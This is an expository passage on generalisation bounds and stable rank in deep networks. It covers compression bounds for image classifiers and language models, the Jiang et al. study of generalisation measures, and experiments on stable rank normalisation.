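The values in the last column come from training a first network on part of the training set and then encoding only the changes that the remaining examples cause. Only those remaining examples count towards $m$. If they caused no change, the file would be empty, and the bound would amount to testing the first network on held-out images. A low value in this column can therefore certify that a network generalises without explaining why, and Lotfi and colleagues argue for priors independent of the data when the aim is explanation.

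Training on a different data set first is less problematic. With a prior fixed in advance, starting from ImageNet weights lowers the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The file then describes only what the network learned from CIFAR-10, and what it learned from ImageNet counts as background knowledge.

### Language models

In 2024 Lotfi and other colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-2 small in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers combined the random subspace with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank. To cap the loss, which normally has no upper limit, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess. The bound on the loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.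 The bound on the rate of wrong predictions was 96.4%.

This method imposes a low ordinary rank to reduce the number of parameters. It does not use the stable ranks of the model's weight matrices.

These bounds treat each document as one example, because tokens in the same document depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, also from 2024, counts each token as an example instead. It does this with a result about martingales, sequences in which each new term has a predictable average given the earlier ones. The text collection used for GPT-2 small has about eight million documents but nine billion tokens, so the permitted file is roughly a thousand times longer. Much milder compression then suffices, and the paper reports bounds better than chance for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that writes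 fluent text.

In exchange, the guarantee covers only new next tokens drawn after contexts that already occur in the training text. It doesn't limit the error on entirely new documents.

More recent bounds mostly reduce what has to be stored in the file. The 2026 bounds for language models that grade text, described earlier, count only the size of a small adaptor added to a frozen model. They also use a code length instead of stable rank.

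### From the Frobenius norm to the rank

Ledent and colleagues keep the singular values in the bound. They start from the Schatten $p$ quasi-norm, the $p$-th root of $\sum_j\sigma_j^p$. At $p=2$ it is the Frobenius norm. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. Dividing the sum by $\sigma_1^p$ gives the measure of rank discussed earlier. A singular value one tenth as large as the largest contributes 0.01 to that measure at $p=2$, 0.1 at $p=1$, 0.32 at $p=0.5$ and 1 at $p=0$.

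There is a reason to expect small values of $p$ to matter in deep networks. Ledent and colleagues build on a theorem of Dai, Karzand and Srebro about linear networks, which have no ReLU steps. If the product of $L$ wide enough matrices has to equal $A$, the smallest possible sum of their squared Frobenius norms is

$$L\sum_j\sigma_j(A)^{2/L}.$$

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, penalises this sum of squares. For a single layer, the penalty is 200 both for the matrix $D$, which has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, and for a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm. For ten layers whose product is the given matrix, the smallest possible penalty is 1,016 for $D$ and 17 for the rank-one matrix, so weight decay strongly favours low rank.

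The proof of the generalisation bound balances two costs. Take a class of $h\times h$ matrices whose Schatten quasi-norm is at most $M$, acting on inputs of length 1 with a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. Cut the singular values at a threshold $\tau$. At most $M^p/\tau^p$ of them lie above it, so the large part costs about $h\,M^p/\tau^p$ parameters. The small part has a squared Frobenius norm of at most $h\tau^2$, and a norm-based argument prices it at $h\tau^2/\varepsilon^2$. Setting the two costs equal gives a total of order

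$$h\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

This produces the exponent $2p/(p+2)$ on the product of spectral norms. For a network, the exponent is zero at $p=0$, so the product drops out and the sample complexity is width × rank × depth².

Even there, the numbers are not informative for networks of ordinary size. For five layers of width 1,000 and exact rank 10, the product is 250,000, and the limit with 50,000 images is about 2.2. The limit falls below 1 only if the ranks are below 2. In the full theorem, the numerical constant and one of the logarithms also multiply to 43 for 60,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, before the ranks and widths are included. Ledent and colleagues state that the bounds are vacuous for large networks unless the bound is aggressively optimised, and they plot the bounds without constants and logarithms.

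Their experiments are better evidence about trends. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000, and held every spectral norm at 1. With moderate values of $p$, the bounds stayed roughly constant between widths of 300 and 700, as did the test error, while a bound that counts parameters grew in proportion to the width. Above a width of 800, the new bounds grew again. They trained only one network per width, so small differences mean little.

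The best choice of $p$ was often 0 for the convolutional layers and moderate for the fully connected ones, where Ledent and colleagues describe 0.2 to 1 as moderate. The stable rank appears at $p=2$, so the tightest bounds usually did not use it.

For the MNIST experiments, they also deliberately encouraged low rank by putting four linear layers before each non-linear hidden layer and using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. Although these networks are not restricted to a random subspace, they are not typical of ordinary training.

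### Heavy-tailed weights

*Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Shin, 2021) relies on a few weights being much larger than the rest. It models the weights as independent draws from a power law, in which the share of weights above a threshold $\tau$ is $(w_{\min}/\tau)^\alpha$. The compression keeps the weights above the threshold and replaces the others with Gaussian noise. If layer $i$ keeps $k_i$ weights, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order $\sqrt{\sum_i k_i/m}$, with no logarithmic factors.

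Despite the title, the main text calculates no value for this bound. For CIFAR-10, the bound would be below 100% only if the whole network kept fewer than 50,000 weights. With $\alpha=3$, keeping only the weights above 4.6 times the smallest weight leaves 1% of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, or 10,000 weights. Five such layers reach the limit, even without counting the information needed to record the weights' positions.

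Shin tested the compression on 12 pre-trained image classifiers, but only on their final layer. Accuracy mostly fell by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, from 93.90% to 89.19%. That network's final layer has only 640 of its roughly 270,000 weights. Counting the other weights in full gives a limit of about 2.3, so the experiment does not show that the bound is informative in practice.

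The proof also seems to have a gap. Every weight in the model is positive, so the small weights add up instead of cancelling. When the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix above, with the same threshold, is multiplied on both sides by a unit vector whose entries are all equal, the small weights contribute about $1{,}400\,w_{\min}$. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the lemma limits the error to about $16\,w_{\min}$ with 99% probability, which is impossible given that contribution. Assuming independent weights with random signs would repair this step, though Shin concedes that independence is probably unrealistic for trained weights.

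This work uses stable rank only in a comparison. Across the pre-trained networks, layers with heavier tails (smaller α) tended to have lower stable rank. But the bound improves when α is larger, because fewer weights exceed a given multiple of the smallest one. Layers that look better by stable rank would therefore tend to look worse by the bound.

### Measuring compression during training

A network can be described without listing its weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the training labels while the network is still learning them.

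The prequential code length $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the total number of bits a sender uses to transmit the training labels to a receiver by the following procedure. Both have the training images, the initial weights and the training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a network, which takes $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits per label for ten classes. Both then train the same network on that block and use its predictions as a code for the next block. Each label in the next block takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that label, so confident correct predictions take few bits. They repeat this until the receiver has every label.

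The receiver can now train the final network too, and so has the model as well as the labels. Let $\hat L$ be the cost of the same labels under the final network. The difference,

$$R=L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L,$$

is the prequential regret. It is the price of not having known the final network from the start, and Yang and colleagues interpret it as an upper limit on the network's description length.

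Their theorem needs a condition on two probabilities of the training labels: the one that the final network assigns must be at least as large as the one that follows from knowing only the final weights and the training procedure. As stated, this is almost never possible. For given weights, both sets of probabilities add up to 1 over all label sequences. So unless the two are equal, the first must be smaller for at least some of the label sequences that could have produced those weights. But a weaker result survives. Write $T$ for the distribution of labels given the final weights, $Q_\theta$ for the final network's predictions, $P$ for the true label distribution and $Q_{\text{preq}}$ for the sequential predictions. With expectations taken over data and training, the definitions give

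$$\mathbb E[R]=I(Y;\theta\mid X)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{preq}})-\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the description length in question, which is the information that the weights $\theta$ contain about the labels $Y$ given the images $X$. The regret is therefore still an upper bound on the description length if the last term is no larger than the middle one. The last term is at most the expected value of $\hat L$, which is small for a network that fits its training data closely.

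The step from description length to test error is less successful. Yang and colleagues consider a random split of $m+n$ labelled examples into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing, and the description has to specify the split as well as the weights. Suppose that a classifier makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong. All $\binom{m+n}{m}$ splits are equally likely, so the chance that a random split puts all the errors on the test side is exactly $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. To rule this case out, the bound would need that chance to be smaller than the description's probability times a factor below 1. But the description's probability is at most $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, because it includes the probability of the split. So neither this bound nor its version for randomised training can exclude a test error of 100%, however small the regret.

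The experiments don't depend on the theorem. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on 15,000 images each. They combined three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes, and ran each of the 27 settings with four random seeds and five subsets of the data. The labels arrived in up to 40 blocks, starting with 100 images and growing geometrically. They calculated the correlations only for networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

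The measures below are the regret, the best combined measure from earlier work on the information bottleneck, and an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set. Information bottleneck theory relates generalisation to how much information a network's internal signals retain about its inputs.

| Measure | Linear (Pearson) correlation with the gap in loss | Linear correlation with the gap in error | Rank (Spearman) correlation with the gap in error |
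|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Encoder and representation information | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The CIFAR-100 experiments used all 50,000 training images and 99 networks, with separate sweeps over five depths, ten strengths of weight decay and twenty dropout rates. The correlations again exceeded 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

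These correlations are impressive but partly built into the measure. Every block after the first is coded by a network not trained on it, so $L_{\text{preq}}$ is mostly a sum of losses on unseen images. Subtracting the final training loss gives roughly the average gap between test and training loss across networks trained on growing portions of the data. This average should track the final gap. The regret is a useful estimate because it needs no additional labelled data, but it does not involve stable rank or identify a property of the weights that causes good generalisation.

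### Does a bound on a compressed network explain an ordinary one?

People who accept all these calculations still disagree about what they explain. Lotfi and colleagues, and later Wilson, hold that tight compression bounds explain much of deep learning. The networks in their bounds have standard architectures, and compression can fail, because a network that has to memorise random labels cannot fit into a small file. So when a small file is enough for real images, that is evidence about the images and the architecture. Lotfi and colleagues also found that large networks compress much further than people had thought, so a network with many parameters need not have learned a complex solution.

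The opposing argument is that the theorem concerns a network nobody would otherwise have trained. Ordinary training changes every weight, with no subspace and no rounding, and the resulting network would need an enormous file. A bound on the substitute therefore doesn't account for the extra freedom. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noisy part of the classifier gave a bound of 2.5 percentage points on the generalisation gap, but this doesn't explain why the noisy part of the original was harmless. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection also applies, since the bound is tight only if real-world functions happen to have short descriptions under the chosen code.

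Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026) prove in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* that a much narrower network of the same depth can closely imitate a fixed network with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, on every input in a bounded region. Unlike most compression results, this one requires agreement away from the training set too.

The construction approximates each layer's output, as a function of the network's input, by its derivatives at one point up to order $k$. With $n$ input values there are $\binom{n+k}{k}$ such derivatives. The construction then uses linear algebra to select at most that many units and recalculate their outgoing weights so that all the derivatives match. The remaining error shrinks geometrically as $k$ grows if the input region is small enough compared with the size of the weights.

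In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five networks, each with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units, on 20,000 points. Reducing the layers to about 28 units cut the number of parameters by a factor of 304, to about 1,740. This raised the error by at most 5% without further training, even though the networks violated the theorem's condition on the input region. At 32 bits per parameter, the counting formula for a classification task of the same size would limit the generalisation gap only to 0.98, so the remaining parameters would still need rounding to give a useful bound.

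The number of inputs is the obstacle for images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and matching even the second derivatives could take up to 4.7 million units per layer. If the images lay exactly on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, matching fifth derivatives would need 3,003 units, but real images are at best near such a surface, and Wang and colleagues don't resolve that case. Their theorem also doesn't cover ReLU. Because it applies even to networks with random weights, the existence of a narrower copy can't by itself distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't.

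The critics seem right that a bound on a substitute leaves part of the explanation missing, but Bazinet and colleagues showed that the size of that part can be measured by counting how often the substitute and the original network disagree on unlabelled images. Their error bound of 35.06% for an ordinarily trained residual network guarantees about 65% accuracy, while the network's actual accuracy was about 94%.

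## Do networks with lower stable rank generalise better?

A bound can be far too large and still order networks correctly by generalisation gap. Testing this requires many networks with different gaps. The best-known collection comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures with the gaps. These include the whole stable-rank bound, the product of spectral norms and the sum of the stable ranks.

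### The networks

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights. Each had three values, which gives $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination and repeated the experiment five times. They also trained networks on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

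Training stopped when a network's loss reached 0.01, and the few networks (under 5%) that never reached it were dropped. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation gap. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so ranking them by gap is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

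### Three ways to score a measure

Kendall's τ is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. A perfect measure therefore scores 1, a random one about 0 and one that is always wrong −1. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

Here is an invented example with two depths and two learning rates:

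| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | High | 50 | 20 |
| Shallow | Low | 60 | 22 |
| Deep | High | 150 | 14 |
| Deep | Low | 180 | 16 |

The measure ranks the two pairs of equal depth correctly and the other four incorrectly, so $\tau=(2-4)/6=-1/3$, which is worse than guessing. At a fixed depth, though, it correctly ranks the learning rates.

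Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate a coefficient for each hyperparameter. They work out τ for the three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, then average over all $3^6=729$ settings of the other six. The mean of the seven coefficients is the granulated coefficient, Ψ. In the invented example the coefficient is 1 for learning rate and −1 for depth, so Ψ is 0. The correction can also lower a score. In their experiment, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would get a respectable τ of 0.362, but a Ψ of only 0.11.

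Their third score tries to get closer to causes. If a hyperparameter changes both the measure and the gap, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. For a random pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the larger measure and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. Let $U_S$ be the values, in both networks, of a set $S$ of hyperparameters. The score is

$$\mathcal K=\min_{|S|\le2}\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}.$$

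The numerator is the information that the order of the measures gives about the order of the gaps to someone who already knows the hyperparameters in $S$. The denominator is how uncertain the order of the gaps was without the measures, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. For example, the number of weights depends only on depth and width in this experiment, so its ratio drops from 0.02 when $S$ is empty to zero when $S$ contains both.

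Even a good predictor would not score 1 on any of these tests, because many of the networks have nearly the same gap. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues use an "oracle" whose prediction is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It scores τ = 0.714 and Ψ = 0.487.

### The whole bound gets the order backwards

The study uses a version of the stable-rank bound that Pitas, Davies and Vandergheynst adapted to convolutional networks. It scores τ = −0.537 and Ψ = −0.434, so it orders only about 23% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The coefficient is negative for all seven hyperparameters and reaches −0.908 for depth. Using the initial weights as the reference point lowers the scores to τ = −0.576 and Ψ = −0.508. Removing the width and depth factors that theorists suspect are artefacts of the proof leaves the scores almost unchanged,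 so those factors do not explain the poor results.

The appendix separates the bound into its parts. One of them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},$$

the sum of the stable ranks, and it does much better than the rest:

| Hyperparameter that varies | Sum of stable ranks | Product of squared spectral norms | Whole bound | Noisy oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.563 | −0.464 | −0.262 | 0.380 |
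| Dropout | 0.351 | −0.724 | −0.762 | 0.657 |
| Learning rate | 0.744 | −0.722 | −0.665 | 0.536 |
| Depth | −0.898 | −0.909 | −0.908 | 0.717 |
| Optimiser | 0.326 | −0.197 | −0.131 | 0.374 |
| Weight decay | 0.665 | −0.142 | −0.073 | 0.388 |
| Width | −0.053 | −0.218 | −0.240 | 0.360 |
| **Mean of the seven (Ψ)** | 0.243 | −0.482 | −0.434 | 0.487 |
| **All pairs (τ)** | −0.008 | −0.559 | −0.537 | 0.714 |

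The τ of −0.008 makes stable rank look useless as a predictor because two strong and opposite effects nearly cancel. When depth stays the same, lower stable ranks usually go with smaller generalisation gaps. When depth changes, a lower sum of stable ranks almost always goes with a larger gap.

Without depth, the coefficients average 0.43 for the sum of stable ranks and 0.45 for the oracle. Only one measure in the same table has a higher average, 0.46. It is a form of sharpness, defined here as how far the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error rises to 10%. Leaving out depth after seeing the results favours stable rank, but there is a reason to do so, since the failure comes from adding up the layers.

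The results are consistent across repetitions. Over five runs, the sum of stable ranks had an average τ of −0.009 and an average Ψ of 0.26. The SVHN table has no row with that name, but one row with an unexplained label probably shows the same quantity. Its coefficients are −0.83 for depth and 0.66 for learning rate, and its Ψ is 0.25.

### Why the sum follows depth

Each network has two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers, plus one more layer at the end, so the sum has 7, 13 or 25 terms. If the average term is 10, the sum is 70, 130 or 250. For the deepest networks to have the same sum as the shallowest, their average term would have to fall to 2.8.

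In this experiment, deeper networks nearly always had smaller generalisation gaps, so any measure that grows with the number of layers gets the order wrong. The sum of stable ranks scores −0.898 for depth, almost the same as the number of weights (−0.909), so when depth changes, the sum behaves much like a count of layers.

Convolutional layers add a further complication, because Jiang and colleagues take the spectral norm of the whole operation on an image but the Frobenius norm of the filter alone. Apart from edge effects, the ratio is then the stable rank of the layer's full matrix divided by the number of positions at which the filter acts. For a 1 × 1 filter, this is exactly the stable rank of the matrix that mixes the channels, so it can't fall below 1. Two of the three layers in each block have 1 × 1 filters, as does the last layer. For a 3 × 3 filter, the ratio can be as low as 1/9.

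Dividing the sum by the number of layers would not change the other six coefficients, because those compare networks of equal depth. Ψ would then be 0.37 even if the average stable rank had no relation to the effect of depth. A positive relation would raise Ψ further.

The study made an adjustment of this sort to the product of spectral norms. It replaced the product with

$$d\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2^2\right)^{1/d},$$

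which is the sum of the squared norms after rescaling the layers to have equal norms. The coefficient for depth jumped from −0.909 to +0.909 and τ rose from −0.559 to 0.102, while the other six coefficients stayed exactly the same. I would not read this as a discovery about spectral norms. It mostly shows how easily the score for depth follows from the choice of formula.

The table for the independence test includes the ratio of the adjusted Frobenius measure to the adjusted spectral measure. By the formulas for the two measures, this ratio is the geometric mean of the layers' stable ranks. With no hyperparameters known, its information score is 0.030, against 0.000 for the sum. A τ of either 0.2 or −0.2 would give a score of roughly 0.030, and the study lists no rank correlation for this ratio, so the score does not show the direction of the relationship.

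### Why stable rank and the bound disagree

The stable rank can fall because the Frobenius norm shrinks or because the spectral norm grows, and both seem to have happened in these networks. When only the learning rate varied, the product of Frobenius norms had a coefficient of 0.538 and the product of spectral norms −0.722, so the networks with smaller gaps tended to have smaller Frobenius norms and larger spectral norms. The same pattern held for batch size and weight decay.

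As with the matrix $D$, lowering the stable rank by raising the spectral norm loosens the bound unless the margin grows to match, especially in deep networks. If each spectral norm in a 13-layer network rises by 10% while the Frobenius norms stay the same, every stable rank falls by 17%, but the sum of the stable ranks times the product of the squared spectral norms grows about tenfold. In practice, dividing by the squared margin changed the coefficients of the spectral product only a little.

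Jiang and colleagues link part of the problem to randomness in training. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in their experiment it tended to go with larger Frobenius and spectral norms. This was unexpected because, in theory, larger norms mean a more flexible network and a greater risk of overfitting. They suggest that dropout may be partly responsible for the growth in the norms.

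### Informative but wrong

The spectral bound scores best of the main norm-based measures on the independence test, with a final score of 0.036, compared with 0.024 for the path norm and 0.050 for an oracle with noise of 5 percentage points. This is consistent with its negative τ, because the test doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship. A measure that orders 23% of pairs correctly is as informative as one that orders 77% correctly, since its predictions can be reversed. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, either gives about 0.22 bits out of 1, which is also the value in the table when no hyperparameter is known.

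Most of this information concerns depth. Once the depths of both networks are known, the bound's score falls from 0.22 to 0.08. Reversing the bound would give a fair predictor for these networks, but nothing in the theory supports doing so, and the result would only be a rule of thumb about these training recipes.

I think the test underrates stable rank. With no hyperparameters known, the sum scores 0.000, because the correct orderings at equal depth cancel the wrong ones between depths. Once depth is known, it scores 0.078, almost the same as the whole bound. The final score is the minimum over all sets $S$, including the empty one, so stable rank's final score is practically zero. The underlying method assumes that two variables with no overall correlation have no direct link, which fails when two opposite effects cancel.

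The test can also be too lenient. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that the test never fixes more than two hyperparameters at a time. If three or more influence both the measure and the generalisation gap, a misleading correlation can remain. Fixing all the hyperparameters would not help, because every measure would then score zero.

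### How often does a measure fail?

A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still fail completely in some settings. Suppose that a measure always orders networks correctly in nine experimental settings and always incorrectly in a tenth. Its average error is only 10%, but a coin toss would do better in the tenth setting. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they score each measure by its worst setting.

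They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of depth, width, learning rate, data set and training set size, using ten random seeds for each. A setting is a pair of combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, for example three blocks against four. For each setting, they compared the ten networks on one side with the ten on the other and recorded how often the measure put their generalisation gaps in the wrong order. They gave little or no weight to differences in the gap that could be due to the finite test set. This left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths, because the gap hardly changed with width. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such differences, which may partly explain the weak scores for width in their study.

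Each of the 24 measures, including the sum of stable ranks, the product of spectral norms and the full combination, got the order wrong for every random seed in at least one setting. The paper shows the scores of individual measures only in plots and doesn't discuss stable rank separately. It describes the product of spectral norms as performing poorly on average, which agrees with the earlier study.

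The failures were not evenly spread, and most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. This is easy for the stable rank measure, because its formula divides the sum of stable ranks by the number of training images $m$ before taking the square root. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images therefore lowers the measure unless the sum grows more than eightfold. Even so, some measures with Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in small networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for the bounds.

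The effect of depth was harder to predict. One sharpness measure did well when depth went from three to four blocks but failed completely when it went from four to five, and nearly all of its failures came from CIFAR-10. The path norm predicted the effect of depth in every setting on SVHN alone, but no measure was much better than chance on average on CIFAR-10 alone, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that were. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks had dropout while those in the later study had none. A score such as Ψ = 0.243 could therefore change with a different collection of networks.

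I think the worst-case standard is right for a theory meant to explain generalisation in all these settings, but it is stricter than necessary for a practical guide. Stable rank may still be useful for comparing learning rates at a fixed depth, even if it fails elsewhere.

### Does it add anything to knowing the training recipe?

Jiang and colleagues also scored some common rules of thumb. The rule that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap scores 0.733, almost the same as the 0.744 for the sum of stable ranks. The rule that more weight decay gives a smaller gap scores 0.735, against 0.665 for the sum of stable ranks, and the rule for dropout scores 0.969 against 0.351. Stable rank does better for the choice of optimiser, scoring 0.326 against −0.055 for the usual ordering. It also has the practical advantage that it can be calculated without knowing how the network was trained.

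These figures also show why the correlations are little evidence of causation. A higher learning rate may lower the stable rank and the generalisation gap by separate routes. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, where the length of the weight vector can predict the error without causing it. If the data are separable, a standard bound on the error grows with this length, so a shorter vector gives a better guarantee. But doubling the vector after training doesn't change any predictions. The length results from the data and the training method, and it carries information about the error only as long as nobody changes it directly. Experiments that deliberately change the stable rank are a better test of cause and effect.

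### Other networks and data

Zhang and Louis checked whether generalisation measures stay about the same when test error does. They trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules. They then paired networks of the same kind whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. Within a pair, the square root of the sum of stable ranks typically differed by about 14%, while the product of spectral norms differed by a factor of about $10^{28}$.

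Stable rank is therefore far less sensitive to details of training than the bound that contains it. This is useful, but it doesn't make stable rank a good predictor. The number of weights doesn't change between such networks, so it can't predict which of them is better. The agreement was also looser in some cases, with a typical difference of 38% for a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST. Two optimisers gave this network slightly different stable ranks although it performed about equally well with both, so small differences in stable rank between networks trained with different optimisers are weak evidence that one generalises better.

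A measure that predicts generalisation on one data set may not do so across data sets. One PAC-Bayes measure, the squared length of the weights divided by the amount of noise they tolerate, did fairly well in the earlier study (Ψ = 0.360). But Zhang and Louis found nearly identical values of it for residual networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although these data sets differ greatly in difficulty and in the resulting generalisation gaps.

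Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, studied hundreds of networks that others had trained and published, using only their weights. They found that norm-based measures correlate well with reported test accuracy among well-trained networks, but often can't distinguish well-trained networks from poorly trained ones.

They tried to predict test accuracy, which can rank networks differently from the generalisation gap. They also compared models from many sources, with different architectures and training recipes, so their result is closer to τ than to the coefficients for single hyperparameters. Differences in size or design could produce such a correlation.

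### A limit on tight bounds

Ranking networks is less ambitious than predicting the size of the generalisation gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, is about predicting the gap. According to Zhang and Louis's summary, it shows that uniformly tight bounds are impossible in overparameterised settings, where networks have more than enough weights to fit the training data.

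Suppose two different rules both fit the training set perfectly, and the trained network follows the first. The network makes no mistakes on new data if the first rule is true, but it may make many if the second is. A bound calculated only from the network and the training set has the same value in both cases, so it must be large to be valid in the second case, which puts it far above the true error in the first.

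Stable rank is calculated from the weights alone, so it uses even less information and can give a tight prediction only with further assumptions about the data or the training method. It could still rank networks usefully, since networks trained in similar ways on the same images may satisfy such assumptions even if nobody has stated them. But the good coefficients at fixed depth then depend on the conditions of the experiment, which covered small convolutional networks and two image data sets. Jiang and colleagues list these restrictions among their study's shortcomings.

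## Does lowering the stable rank improve generalisation?

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, networks of equal depth with lower stable ranks tended to generalise better, but the training settings may have caused both. A direct test is to lower the stable rank, keep the rest of the training recipe the same and measure the generalisation gap. Sanyal and colleagues ran such a test in 2020 with a method they call stable rank normalisation.

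### Setting the stable rank of a matrix

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which makes its spectral norm 1. Neither this nor dividing by the Frobenius norm changes the stable rank, which depends only on the ratios of the singular values. Lowering it requires shrinking the other singular values relative to the largest.

Sanyal and colleagues look for the matrix closest to the original $W$ that has the desired stable rank $r$:

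$$\min_{\hat W}\|W-\hat W\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{sr}(\hat W)=r,$$

where $r$ is at least 1 and below the stable rank of $W$. One can also require that the $k$ largest singular values stay as they are. The best $\hat W$ has the same singular vectors as $W$, so only the stretch factors change. With $k=1$, the solution keeps $\sigma_1$ and multiplies every other singular value by

$$\frac{\sigma_1\sqrt{r-1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2+\cdots}}.$$

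The squares of the smaller singular values then add up to $(r-1)\sigma_1^2$, which makes the stable rank exactly $r$.

Take the matrix $D$, with one singular value of 10, a hundred of 1 and a stable rank of 2, and set the target to 1.5. The factor is 0.71, so the hundred small singular values fall to 0.71 and the 10 stays. Deleting fifty of them would also give a stable rank of 1.5, but the result would be 7.1 away from $D$ in Frobenius norm instead of 2.9. With $k=0$ the distance is only 2.4, because the solution lowers the small values less, to 0.80, and raises the 10 to 11.4. Sanyal and colleagues want to control the spectral norm as well, so they use $k=1$ in training. Each training step then works as follows for every layer:

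1. Estimate the largest singular value and its two singular vectors by multiplying a stored vector by the matrix and its transpose.
2. Divide the matrix by that singular value.
3. Take away the top direction and measure the Frobenius norm of the rest. If it exceeds $\sqrt{r-1}$, shrink the rest until it equals $\sqrt{r-1}$.
4. Run the network with the resulting matrix, and use the gradient to update the original one.

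Dividing $D$ by 10 turns its singular values into 1 and a hundred copies of 0.1. Without the top direction, the matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1. The target limits this norm to $\sqrt{0.5}$, so the hundred values shrink from 0.1 to about 0.071. The procedure takes about as much computation as spectral normalisation, which also needs the top singular value.

The target stable rank for each layer was a fraction $c$ of the matrix's smaller dimension, with $c$ equal to 0.3 or 0.5 for classifiers. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the target is therefore 300 or 500, far above the value of 10 in the five-layer example. If a layer is already below its target, step 3 does nothing.

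### Image classifiers

Sanyal and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, with five random seeds each. They compared ordinary training, spectral normalisation alone, and spectral normalisation with the stable-rank constraint. The comparison between the last two matters most here because both set every spectral norm to about 1.

ResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, had a test accuracy of 72.4% with ordinary training, 71.5% with spectral normalisation alone and 73.2% with the constraint. The constrained networks had the highest average accuracy on all five architectures, although on AlexNet the version with $c=0.5$ tied with spectral normalisation.

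The improvement in test accuracy does not match the change in the generalisation bounds. For a wide residual network, Sanyal and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the main factor in the stable-rank bound, using the margin of each of 10,000 images. The 90th percentile was 11.2 with ordinary training, 4.5 with spectral normalisation and 4.4 with the stable-rank constraint at $c=0.3$. Nearly all of the reduction came from spectral normalisation, which slightly lowered this network's test accuracy, whereas accuracy rose with the constraint even though the bound hardly changed.

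A better way to isolate the gap between training and test accuracy is to stop every network at the same training accuracy, so that a higher test accuracy means a smaller gap. Sanyal and colleagues also did this, stopping most networks when they first reached 99%, and the constrained networks still had higher test accuracy than both alternatives. This is their best evidence that the constraint improves generalisation. They used a different stopping rule for AlexNet because its training accuracy never exceeded 55% with $c=0.3$.

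In another experiment with AlexNet, Sanyal and colleagues found that the generalisation gap shrank steadily as they lowered $c$, but the test error was lowest at $c=0.5$ and rose below that. The tighter constraints kept the network from fitting the training images, and the increase in training error outweighed the reduction in the gap.

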